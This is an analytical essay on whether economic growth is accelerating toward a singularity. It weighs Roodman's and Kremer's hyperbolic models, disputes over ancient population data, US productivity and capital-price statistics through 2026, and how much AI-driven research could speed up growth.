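The data run from 10,000 BC, when four million people lived on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when world output was $73.6 trillion. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of world output raises its growth rate by about 46%. This acceleration is weaker than Kremer's but still hyperbolic.

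Starting from 2019, the median date for the explosion in output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. If the equation holds forever, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but this shouldn't be taken as a probability about the actual world. Other choices of data give median dates between 2041 and 2060.

Shocks greatly affect when growth explodes. Roodman simulated twenty histories starting in 10,000 BC. In one, growth exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not done so by AD 5000. Because the timing varies this much, a single real history is weak evidence of exactly when an explosion is due.

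Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted each observation from earlier data alone. World output was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990, it has stayed low in the predicted range. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly, without long runs on one side. Growth sped up more abruptly in the industrial revolution than the model would predict, and recent growth has been slower than predicted.

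Recent growth has been far below the hyperbolic trend. A smooth curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 has a growth rate of 1/(0.55 × years remaining), which is 6.5% in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. Actual growth averaged 3.7% between 2000 and 2019. A comment on *Hyperbolic growth* points out that the world economy grew by about 6% in 1965 and only about 3.5% three doublings later. With B = 0.55, the growth rate should have roughly tripled over that period. 1965 was an unusually good year, but no plausible adjustment for that would explain the difference.

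Roodman nevertheless thinks steady growth is the harder pattern to explain. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If reinvestment doubles all four, output quadruples, because twice the labour, capital and skills are used with technology that is twice as productive. Reinvesting at the same rate then raises each of the four from two units to six, and output from 4 to 36. Textbook models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates regardless of output. In Roodman's model, where every input responds to output, steady positive growth is essentially impossible.

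### The dispute over ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that there is a long trend to extrapolate. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Competing population series rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because their compilers copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

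Roodman takes his population figures from the same sources as Kremer but has to construct much of the income data. He assumes that income per person rose and fell with population between the few early dates that have estimates. World income per person therefore dips after the Black Death in his series, although historians think survivors in Europe became richer.

Researchers agree that growth is much faster now than in 10,000 BC, but not on whether it was already accelerating before the industrial revolution, as Kremer's theory requires. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Garfinkel, showed that the answer depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate would have produced a 13,000-fold rise over the preceding 10,000 years. The usual estimates, four million people in 10,000 BC and 300 million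 in AD 1, imply only a 75-fold rise, so growth must have accelerated. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise, and the evidence of acceleration disappears. In the database Roodman uses to gauge uncertainty, the estimate for AD 1 has a margin of error of 75% either way.

Christiano accepted that these data are too noisy to show acceleration between the farming and industrial revolutions. Roodman tested his own results by scaling all the early figures up or down in line with their uncertainty, which moved the median explosion date only to 2043 or 2050. This test addresses the possibility that the early figures are all too high or all too low, but it does less to rule out errors that vary from century to century and create a false trend.

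Garfinkel also ran a regression on population data only up to 1700 and estimated B at between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth and excludes Kremer's value. Roodman objected that any B above zero matters because it still produces a singularity, and Garfinkel agreed. Roodman's estimate for population is about half of Kremer's, near the top of Garfinkel's range. The pre-industrial figures are therefore of little help in distinguishing a slow hyperbola from an exponential, even if they are reliable.

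Archaeologists also estimate roughly how many people lived in a region from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. Garfinkel found bursts of growth in different regions at different times, which the original papers tend to link to the beginning of intensive farming. Christiano replied that a smoothly accelerating process with random shocks would produce similar bursts, and doubted that the method works when people change how they live and what they leave behind. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that these data are useless for the question.

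More recently, Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* fitted population data from 10,000 BC to 2023. Growth was exponential at first, then gradually became faster, and turned hyperbolic only around 1700, with the fitted hyperbola reaching a singularity in 2030. This result fits Garfinkel's account better than Kremer's, though it relies on the same kind of estimates of ancient populations.

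Because the early data are so poor, much of the argument is about which pattern is more plausible before looking at the data. Christiano prefers the hyperbola because it needs fewer parameters, and because growth since 1500 has risen too continuously to fit a model with three exponentials. Garfinkel replies that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look continuous, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population a one-off boost early in that period. He also thinks pre-industrial economies were different in kind, because they got nearly all their energy from plants and organised research played almost no part in their growth. Christiano responds that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump less likely, unless something made them all change together.

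### Births, and machines as a substitute

In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the model's fit to history reasonable but ambiguous. Only the link from output to population has clearly broken. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) plots how long the world economy took to double at each point in history. Until around 1960, the doubling times fell along an almost straight line that would have reached zero in the early 21st century.

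Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half by 2015–20. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Output still funds capital and research, but higher output no longer leads to more people.

Whether growth can keep accelerating when the workforce doesn't grow in response to output depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Roodman's illustrative model gives capital, labour and skills a weight of 0.3 each in production, and technology a weight of 1. If output rises by 1% and all the inputs respond, capital, labour and skills each eventually rise by 1%. Technology rises by only about 0.25%, if research is as difficult as Roodman infers from recent American data. Together these add 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 1.15% to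 output. Each round of growth is larger than the last, so growth accelerates. If the number of workers doesn't respond, the total is 0.85%, so each round is smaller and the acceleration dies out. With Roodman's more optimistic default for research, technology rises by 0.67% and growth accelerates even with a fixed workforce.

AI that can do people's work could restore the missing 0.3 because AI systems can copy themselves, as a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *1960* points out. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion. This step cannot be tested against the historical record because there has been no period in which factories could build workers.

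Restoring the feedback loop might not lead to lasting abundance. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity depletes, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He treats the result as a sign of instability rather than a forecast, partly because people in the simulation don't change their behaviour as resources run out.

### The next few decades

Extrapolating from long series gives unreliable dates for a growth explosion. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, data from AD 0 to 500 put the explosion between 1700 and 2000, data from 500 to 1000 put it around 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 put it in the late 20th century. Roodman's median date also moved later, from 2031 with data up to 2000 (31 years away) to 2047 with data up to 2019 (28 years away). Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, notes that the model gives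 a 50% chance that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2043, and weighs this against standard extrapolations of 3% or less.

The record undermines the assumption that growth must stay near its recent rate, even if Garfinkel is right that growth sped up in separate jumps. He reasons that if the growth rate has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump is above 50%, depending on one's prior, but this does not show when it would happen. Christiano's reading of the history is "maybe, maybe not", and he thinks decades of slow growth have made further stagnation more likely.

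The weight given to the recent decades of slower growth depends on how one measures time. They are a tiny part of 12,000 years, but if each doubling of output brings a chance of acceleration, as Christiano assumes, they count for much more. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled about nine times between 10,000 BC and 1820 and between six and seven times since. Growth slowed over the three most recent doublings, which is substantial evidence that the old feedback loop through population has stopped. It is much weaker evidence about a feedback loop through machines, which could hardly have begun while machines were unable to do most human work.

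## Productivity growth and research effort

If economic growth is accelerating, productivity growth should be rising. Nordhaus tested this by tracking US total factor productivity (TFP) decade by decade from 1890 to 2014. He found that TFP growth rose from the late 19th century, peaked in the 1950s and slowed sharply after 1970, averaging 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014. He calls this test decidedly negative for the singularity.

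### The record up to late 2026

Productivity growth has picked up since then. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle (2007 to 2019). But 2.2% is also the average since 1947, so productivity growth has only returned to its post-war norm.

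Productivity growth in a single quarter, or even a single year, is a poor guide to the underlying rate. The bureau now puts growth at 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, which shows no clear trend. In November 2026 it raised its estimate for the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%, and it will publish a revised estimate for the third quarter on 8 December. The improvement is also uneven, with manufacturing productivity rising by only 0.4% over the year to the third quarter.

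Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has improved less than growth in output per hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that TFP grew by 1.0% a year between 2019 and 2025. That is up from 0.6% in 2007–19, but no faster than the 1.0% that Nordhaus counted as a failed test. TFP growth also fell from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, and this drop accounts for most of that year's slowdown in output per hour.

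Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, compares the recent upswing with the boom of 1996–2004, when computers and the internet spread through American business:

| Average annual growth, US business sector | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| TFP | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The TFP figures here exclude changes in utilisation, meaning how hard people work and how many hours a week machines run. When demand is strong, firms get more out of the same staff and equipment without better technology. Output per hour has grown one percentage point faster since 2023 than in 2005–2022, but TFP accounts for only 0.2 points of that. Most of the rest came from heavier investment and higher utilisation.

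The latest figures are weaker still. In the San Francisco Fed's quarterly series, updated in August 2026, TFP rose by 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, but utilisation-adjusted TFP fell by 0.4%. Later revisions raised second-quarter output, so the fall may turn out to be smaller.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between long spells of high and low productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability of being in a high-growth spell is 57% based on output per hour, but only 21% based on total factor productivity (TFP). Output per hour also started to pull away from TFP around the middle of 1996. With data only up to 1997, the model's probabilities were rising but inconclusive, although the boom had already begun, so it can take years to recognise a real change.

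Even a clear result from this model would provide little evidence about a singularity. The model is designed to detect a switch from one steady growth rate to another, and a repeat of the 1990s would mean growth of about 3% a year for a decade or so. Accelerating growth would mean repeated switches, each to a higher rate.

### Whether AI explains the recent rise

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, argues that AI is already raising American productivity. In February 2026 he estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He based the estimate on a large downward revision to job growth in a year of strong output growth. He cautioned that confirming the trend would take several more periods of strong growth. The official figure for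 2025 is now 2.3%.

Experiments on particular tasks support him. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports that in his own research, a language model made some customer service agents 34% more productive. The effect on the whole economy is harder to estimate. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (February 2026) attempts this using the share of American working hours that involve generative AI, which rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI makes people 15–30% more productive during those hours, the additional 1.6% of hours raises productivity by 0.24–0.48%.

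The Economist thinks this is too generous because it assumes people use all the time they save well. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports a much lower estimate from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point *in total* since 2019. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, and rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

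If AI were the main cause, productivity should have risen most in the industries that use it most. Li compared each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2024–25 with its contribution in 2006–19. Professional services, which use AI heavily, contributed more than before, but information, finance and education, which also use it heavily, did not. The timing also suggests that AI was not the main cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the pickup probably reflects factors already at work before generative AI spread. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026.

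There are several other possible explanations for the rise in US productivity. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* suggests that the strong output growth may come from building AI infrastructure rather than from using AI. It also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. According to The Economist, tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is low, and this raised the average across the remaining workforce. Part of the rise may also be a measurement error. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) warns that the benchmark employment data may leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If the statistics count these workers' output but not their hours, they overstate productivity.

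The effect of AI is easier to find in a single occupation. Mukherjee's *The AI productivity boom has begun* describes a study by Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell and two other economists that infers the effect on software engineering from share prices. They excluded software companies and chip suppliers, and tested whether other firms' shares rose more with an index of AI stocks if the firms spent more on programmers. Between November 2022 and December 2025, investors came to value AI's effect on software engineering as highly as a permanent 32.6% rise in its productivity. Much of that value comes from gains expected in the future, and the occupation is small. If programmers earned 1.5% of national income, a 32.6% rise in their productivity would produce a one-time increase in output of about 0.5%.

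Brynjolfsson has a $400 bet with Robert Gordon, the economic historian whose figures Nordhaus used for the early decades, that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s. Growth has averaged 2.2% for nearly seven years, so Brynjolfsson would win with roughly 1% a year for the rest of the decade. He may well win, but 1.8% is below the post-war average, so a win would not be evidence of acceleration.

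### Output that the statistics miss

Productivity may be growing much faster than the statistics show. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that devices, apps and other digital inventions were causing an explosion of productivity that statisticians had no good way to measure. The Adam Smith Institute's *We don’t believe the productivity numbers about AI* makes the same argument about AI. It gives the example of a couple of hundred engineers at Facebook who provided free calls and messages to a large part of humanity, while the statistics included their hours but no output.

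Nordhaus accepts that some measurements are poor. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and was roughly as good as a separate camera costing $100–200, yet American statisticians made no explicit adjustment for the quality of mobile phones. Varian estimated that people were taking 20 times as many photos as before. Nordhaus puts the benefit at around $25 billion a year, or about 10% of what American consumers spent on phones, telecommunications and internet access. Those categories make up only 2.3% of consumer spending, so even this large improvement is worth about 0.2% of consumption.

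Moreover, firms rather than households buy most information technology, and Nordhaus argues that errors in measuring its quality mostly cancel out across the economy. Suppose an airline buys software whose quality the statistics greatly understate, and uses it to fill more seats. The extra passengers raise the airline's output, while its measured inputs barely change, so its TFP rises. The error moves productivity growth from the software industry to the airline, but the economy-wide total is about right.

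If statisticians were missing a huge improvement in information technology, TFP should have been accelerating in the industries that use it. Nordhaus tested this by comparing growth in 1987–2000 with growth in 2000–2014, and found no general acceleration. TFP growth slowed in 20 of the 34 industries and industry groups he lists. It was by far the fastest in the computer industry, at nearly 8% a year over the whole period, but it slowed there too, from 11.0% to 4.5%. Some of the largest increases in TFP growth were in industries that rely heavily on information technology, such as data processing, but oil and gas extraction also had a large increase.

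The test works best where output is easy to count, as in steel or corn, and is much weaker for finance and health care. It does not apply to products that households use directly, so Nordhaus makes a separate estimate for those. In 2002 consumers bought 23% of the information technology sold in the United States, and their purchases equaled about 2.5% of GDP. If statisticians missed improvements of 10% a year in these products, which he considers surely an upper bound, they would understate economic growth by 2.5% of 10%, or 0.25 percentage points a year. Nordhaus's paper gives 0.025 points and concludes that this explains almost none of the productivity slowdown. The correct figure is ten times larger and would explain a small part of it.

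This estimate leaves out free services because it weights each product by what people spend on it. Chad Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much output would have to be missing from the statistics to explain the slowdown. American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Without that drop, output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher, or more than $9,000 per person. All the estimates he reviewed of the internet's value to its users fall far short of that, including those that put a price on the time people spend online.

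Syverson also found that productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no worse in those that produced or used more information technology. If the missing output came from the digital industries, their true growth would have to be several times what the statistics recorded.

Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it has been getting worse. Output statistics left out free television and radio long before free search engines existed, and statisticians have always struggled to measure new products. In a 2016 paper for the Brookings Institution, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found that errors in measuring computer hardware had hidden more growth in 1995–2004 than afterwards, because the United States later made less of its own hardware.

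These findings concern a slowdown that began around 2005. AI could create new gaps in the statistics. For example, if people get free medical or legal advice that they would once have paid for, recorded output could fall. But these gaps would have to become enormous to hide a singularity. If true growth exceeded recorded growth by five percentage points a year, the statistics would be missing nearly 40% of output after a decade.

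### Investment that the statistics miss

A second kind of error concerns timing. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that a major new technology makes measured productivity too low at first and too high later. To use the technology well, firms have to retrain staff, reorganise their work and develop new products. These are investments, but the national accounts don't count most of them as such.

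Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. It assigns five of them to redesigning its work around AI. Recorded output falls to 95 units, so recorded productivity falls by 5%, although the five are producing something valuable. A few years later, they return to their old jobs and the redesigned company makes 110 units, so recorded productivity rises by 16%. Part of this rise is the return on the redesign, but because the redesign was never recorded as capital, the whole return appears as TFP.

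For the economy as a whole, the error in TFP growth is approximately

recorded growth − true growth = s × (growth of hidden capital − growth of recorded inputs) − (annual rise in hidden investment as a share of output)

where s is the share of income that the hidden capital earns. At first there is little hidden capital and hidden investment is rising quickly, so recorded growth is too low. Later the investment levels off while the capital keeps growing, and recorded growth is too high.

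Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that American TFP in 2017 would have been 15.9% higher if the accounts had included the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software. That gap built up over decades, so including this investment would raise annual TFP growth by a few tenths of a percentage point.

AI may be following the same pattern. 冯 reports that Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet seen results, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not really started. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it and are much more productive as a result.

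The J-curve makes flat productivity weaker evidence against acceleration, but only for a limited time. Under the formula, hiding one percentage point of growth each year requires unmeasured investment to rise by at least 1% of output each year. After ten years, this investment would take up an additional tenth of output, and firms would almost certainly notice. Spending on data centres is not part of it, because the national accounts already count that spending.

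The J-curve also weakens the evidence for acceleration. If Brynjolfsson is right that earlier investments in new technology have begun to raise measured output, some of the growth now appearing in the statistics took place in earlier years. A rise in measured productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.5% could then reflect a smaller and steadier improvement in technology.

### More researchers, the same growth

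A different test changed growth theory itself. Around 1990, economists such as Paul Romer built models in which people produce technology by doing research. In the simplest version,

growth rate of A = k × L

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and k is a constant. A given number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already is. Twice as many researchers therefore means twice the growth rate, permanently, and a research workforce that keeps expanding means growth that keeps accelerating.

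*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995) and a companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, test the prediction that productivity growth is proportional to the number of researchers. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in the late 1980s. If growth had been 2% a year in 1950, the prediction implies that it would have reached about 10% by the late 1980s. Actual total factor productivity (TFP) growth was flat or falling. The number of researchers also rose steeply in France, Germany and Japan, and growth did not accelerate there either.

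This was a powerful test because a fivefold increase in research effort should have had an effect far too large for oil shocks or measurement errors to hide. Nordhaus cites Jones's work to explain why empirical economists have not taken unbounded growth seriously. Productivity growth has not accelerated, and the models that predict acceleration assume that research has no diminishing returns.

#### Two ways to repair the theory

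Jones's own repair was to let ideas get harder to find. Dividing his equation for new ideas by A gives

growth rate of A = k × L^λ / A^β

where λ again reflects duplication among researchers and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth stays constant only if the top and the bottom of this fraction grow at the same rate, which happens when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

In semi-endogenous growth theory, steady growth requires a research workforce that keeps growing. A larger but constant workforce raises the level of technology but does not permanently change its growth rate. Economists call the theory semi-endogenous because growth comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. The theory fits Jones's data, since a fivefold increase in researchers can be just enough to keep growth constant. It is also compatible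 with a very long history of accelerating growth, because for most of that history extra output led to more people.

A competing revision of the theory keeps the idea that research can sustain growth indefinitely. In *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt (2007) defend a "Schumpeterian" theory, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new products displace old ones. As an economy gets bigger, it makes more kinds of product, and research spreads out across them. Growth then depends on the number of researchers per product. If the number of products rises in line with the population, growth therefore depends on the share of the economy's resources that goes into research. That share has been much more stable than the number of researchers, so the theory also explains why growth did not accelerate.

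Ha and Howitt argue that the American data since the 1950s favour their version. The research workforce grew more and more slowly over the second half of the century. On Jones's theory, TFP growth should also have declined, but they found no such decline. Jones's defenders can reply that growth may stay above its long-run rate for decades while the economy adjusts.

Individual products allow a cleaner comparison. If the Schumpeterian theory is right and research is merely spread over more products, a constant number of researchers working on one product should keep improving it at a constant rate. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), using data on computer chips, crops, medicines and individual firms. They divided the rate of improvement in each case by the number of researchers, calculated as research spending divided by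 the wage of skilled workers.

Computer chips are the best-known case of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by nearly 7% a year. For the whole American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate, research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

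This is strong evidence against the simple Schumpeterian account for the products in the study, but it is less conclusive for the economy as a whole. TFP growth can slow for reasons unrelated to research, such as regulation or the end of a long shift from farms to factories, and the calculation would count any such slowdown as a fall in research productivity.

### What if AI did the research?

The ratio λ/β in Jones's equation is often called the returns to research. In the long run, doubling research effort multiplies technology by 2 to the power of this ratio. Bloom and colleagues take λ as 1 and calculate β by dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the annual improvement in technology. They get a β of 3.1 for the American economy, so the returns to research are about a third, and doubling research effort eventually improves technology by only about 25%.

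Poor returns of this kind would still allow a dramatic burst of growth. Suppose TFP is growing by 1% a year and research effort by 3%, which is consistent with λ = 1 and β = 3. AI then makes research effort ten times larger overnight, after which it goes back to growing by 3% a year. TFP growth immediately jumps to 10%, but each advance makes the next one harder:

| Period after the jump | Average TFP growth per year |
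|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | 5.0% |
| Years 11–20 | 2.4% |
| Years 21–30 | 1.8% |
| Long run | 1.0% |

Technology ends up 2.15 times as advanced as it would have been otherwise. In the first years of such a burst, productivity statistics would look much as they would at the start of a singularity, but growth would then decline instead of continuing to rise.

For growth to keep accelerating, better technology has to increase research effort faster than it makes research harder. Suppose AI does the research, a constant fraction of output pays for it, and the number of workers is fixed. A 1% improvement in TFP eventually raises output by 1/(1 − α)%, where α is capital's share of income, because part of the extra output goes into more capital. Research effort rises by the same percentage. Growth accelerates if

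λ/β > 1 − α

With capital's share (α) at a third, the returns to research have to exceed 0.67, about twice the estimate for the American economy. On these figures, automating research alone would not be enough to accelerate growth. This threshold falls as machines take over more of production. If capital's share rose above two thirds, returns of a third would be enough, so automating both production and research could produce an acceleration that neither would produce alone.

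Returns to research look far higher in some individual fields. Research productivity in chips fell by nearly 7% a year, so progress took more and more people, but the chips themselves improved by about 35% a year. Each 1% improvement therefore lowered research productivity by only about 0.2%, which means β was 0.2 and the returns to research were about 5. If better chips could do the work of chip designers, progress would accelerate unless something else, such as the time needed to build factories, held it back.

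With computing power held constant, the AI software loop accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that returns to research are above 1. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated returns of about 0.83 for Stockfish, a chess program whose development is unusually well documented. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

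Whether the returns to research are above or below 1 may matter less than it seems. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the returns are 1.2 and growth accelerates without limit, but slowly. After software has become a thousand times more efficient, it is improving only about twice as fast as at the start. If β is 0.72 instead, the returns are 0.83 and progress slows down, but after the same thousandfold improvement, software is still improving at about 43% of its initial rate. In either case, AI would have changed enormously before anyone could tell from the data which path it was on.

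These estimates also treat research as a single input, whereas AI research needs both researchers and computers to run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from four leading AI companies to estimate how easily one can replace the other. In one version of their model, the elasticity of substitution is about 2.6, so a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computers. The other version accounts for experiments on the most advanced models getting bigger and more expensive. Its elasticity is close to zero, so millions of additional AI researchers would add little without more computers.

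## Capital prices, the capital-output ratio and information capital

For machines to make growth accelerate, information capital has to keep getting cheaper and make up a growing share of the capital stock. Nordhaus looked for signs of this in American data on capital prices, the real capital-output ratio and the composition of capital from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates American GDP.

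### Why capital should get cheaper faster and faster

A firm choosing between a machine and a worker compares the machine's price with the wage. In Nordhaus's simulation, each unit of capital does 10% more work every year while wages rise. A given amount of machine work gets about 13% cheaper relative to labour each year when the economy is growing at 5% a year and wages at 4%, and about 22% cheaper when growth reaches 20% and wages are rising by 16%.

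In a real economy, the changing mix of capital adds to this effect. Suppose that, relative to wages, the price of information capital falls by 10% a year and the price of all other capital by 1%. If information capital makes up a tenth of the stock, the average price falls by 1.9% a year. If it makes up half, the average falls by 5.5%, and if it makes up nine tenths, by 9.1%. As long as information capital's share of the stock is rising, the price of capital as a whole should therefore fall faster and faster, even if computers improve at a steady pace.

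### Adjusting prices for quality

Suppose a server cost $10,000 last year, and its replacement costs $11,000 but is 50% more powerful. If buyers would have paid $15,000 last year for a machine that good, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 27%, even though the unadjusted price has risen by 10%.

Statisticians can track the price of one computer model over time and link old and new models using the months when both are on sale. Alternatively, they can use a hedonic index, which estimates by regression how much buyers pay for features such as memory and speed, and uses those estimates to calculate what a new machine would have cost last year. They then divide spending by the price index to get real investment, add up real investment from past years and subtract depreciation to get the real capital stock. If the index leaves out a quality improvement, the measured price is too high and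 measured real investment is too low by the same factor.

The result depends heavily on what counts as quality. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* for computers fell by about 17% a year between 1960 and 2000. In Nordhaus's data, the cost of a standard computation fell roughly twice as fast. (His figure of 53% a year is probably the growth in computations per dollar, which implies a fall in cost of about 35% a year, because a 53% annual fall would have put the cost far below the range of his chart.) Both measures can be right, because a computer that is twice as fast is not worth twice as much to most buyers.

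### The record up to 2012

In the 2015 version of his article, Nordhaus found that the price of private fixed assets fell relative to wages by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012. The decline slowed after 2000, whereas it should have sped up if growth were accelerating.

Even this modest decline came from rising wages. By Nordhaus's figures, wages in private business grew by 2.3%, 2.6% and 1.5% a year relative to the price of output over roughly the same periods. The price of capital must therefore have risen by about 1% a year relative to output. Computers were getting much cheaper, but most capital consists of buildings and ordinary equipment, whose prices did not fall in the same way. Nordhaus dropped the price test from his main list in the 2017 revision and moved the chart to an appendix.

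His other two tests use the following figures. The bureau adjusts the quantities of capital for quality, and the shares are in current dollars.

| Type of private capital | Growth of real capital-output ratio per year, 1960–1990 | 1990–2000 | 2000–2012 | Share of all private capital, 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All private capital | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
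| Information processing equipment | 6.4% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Computers (part of the row above) | – | 21.1% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Software | 18.2% | 10.2% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Research and development | 2.5% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

The overall capital-output ratio fell in all three periods, although Nordhaus expected it to rise at an accelerating rate. Information capital grew faster than output, but the gap in growth rates narrowed for equipment and software. Information capital was also too small to affect the total much. In 2000–2012, equipment, software and research together added only about a quarter of a percentage point a year to the overall ratio.

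Nordhaus counts the composition test as weakly positive because information capital became a larger part of the stock. That result depends on what counts as information capital. Equipment and software rose from 1.8% of private capital in 1960 to 5.2% in 1990, but were only 5.3% in 2012. Nearly all the growth in information capital's share after 1990 came from research and development and from creative works such as films. Much research has little to do with computers, so this growth is weak evidence that information technology was coming to dominate the capital stock. Even with his broad definition, Nordhaus calculated that at the 1960–2012 rate of increase, information capital would not reach 80% of the stock within a century.

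### One identity behind the tests

These results are not independent, because the value of capital equals its price times its quantity. Dividing by the value of output gives

real capital-output ratio = current-dollar capital-output ratio ÷ (price of capital / price of output)

or, approximately,

growth of real ratio = growth of current-dollar ratio − growth of capital's relative price

The real capital-output ratio for computers rose by 21.1% a year in the 1990s, almost entirely because computer prices fell. They fell by nearly 18% a year while general prices rose by about 2%, so the real ratio would have risen by more than 20% a year even if the dollar value of computers had only kept pace with output. In 2000–2012 the dollar value of computers fell by about 5% a year relative to output, but the real ratio still rose by 6.3%.

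The composition test follows from the same arithmetic. A type of capital makes up a larger share of the stock if its quantity, relative to other capital, grows faster than its relative price falls. Computers no longer met this condition after 1990. Given the change in price, the change in quantity determines the change in share, so the three tests are not three independent pieces of evidence.

Any error in quality adjustment also affects both the price and quantity tests. If true computer prices fell ten percentage points a year faster than the official index shows, the real stock of computers grew roughly ten points a year faster than measured, but the current-dollar share would not change. The composition test, which uses that share, is therefore the most reliable of the three. It should also be the easiest to pass if machines are replacing other inputs.

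### Computer prices since 2012

The Bureau of Economic Analysis has continued its computer price index, and the long decline has ended:

| Period | Average annual change in computer prices |
|---|---|
| 1960–1990 | −17.2% |
| 1990–2000 | −17.7% |
| 2000–2012 | −9.0% |
| 2012–2020 | −0.8% |
| 2020–2025 | +1.5% |
| Year to the first quarter of 2026 | +5.0% |

These are dollar prices, not adjusted for inflation. By the end of 2025, computers cost about 4% more than in 2017, while the Bureau of Economic Analysis's price index for all other output had risen by 31%. Computers had therefore become about 20% cheaper relative to everything else, or 2.7% a year. Their relative price was still falling slightly during 2025, but it probably rose in early 2026, because computer prices went up by 3.3% in a single quarter.

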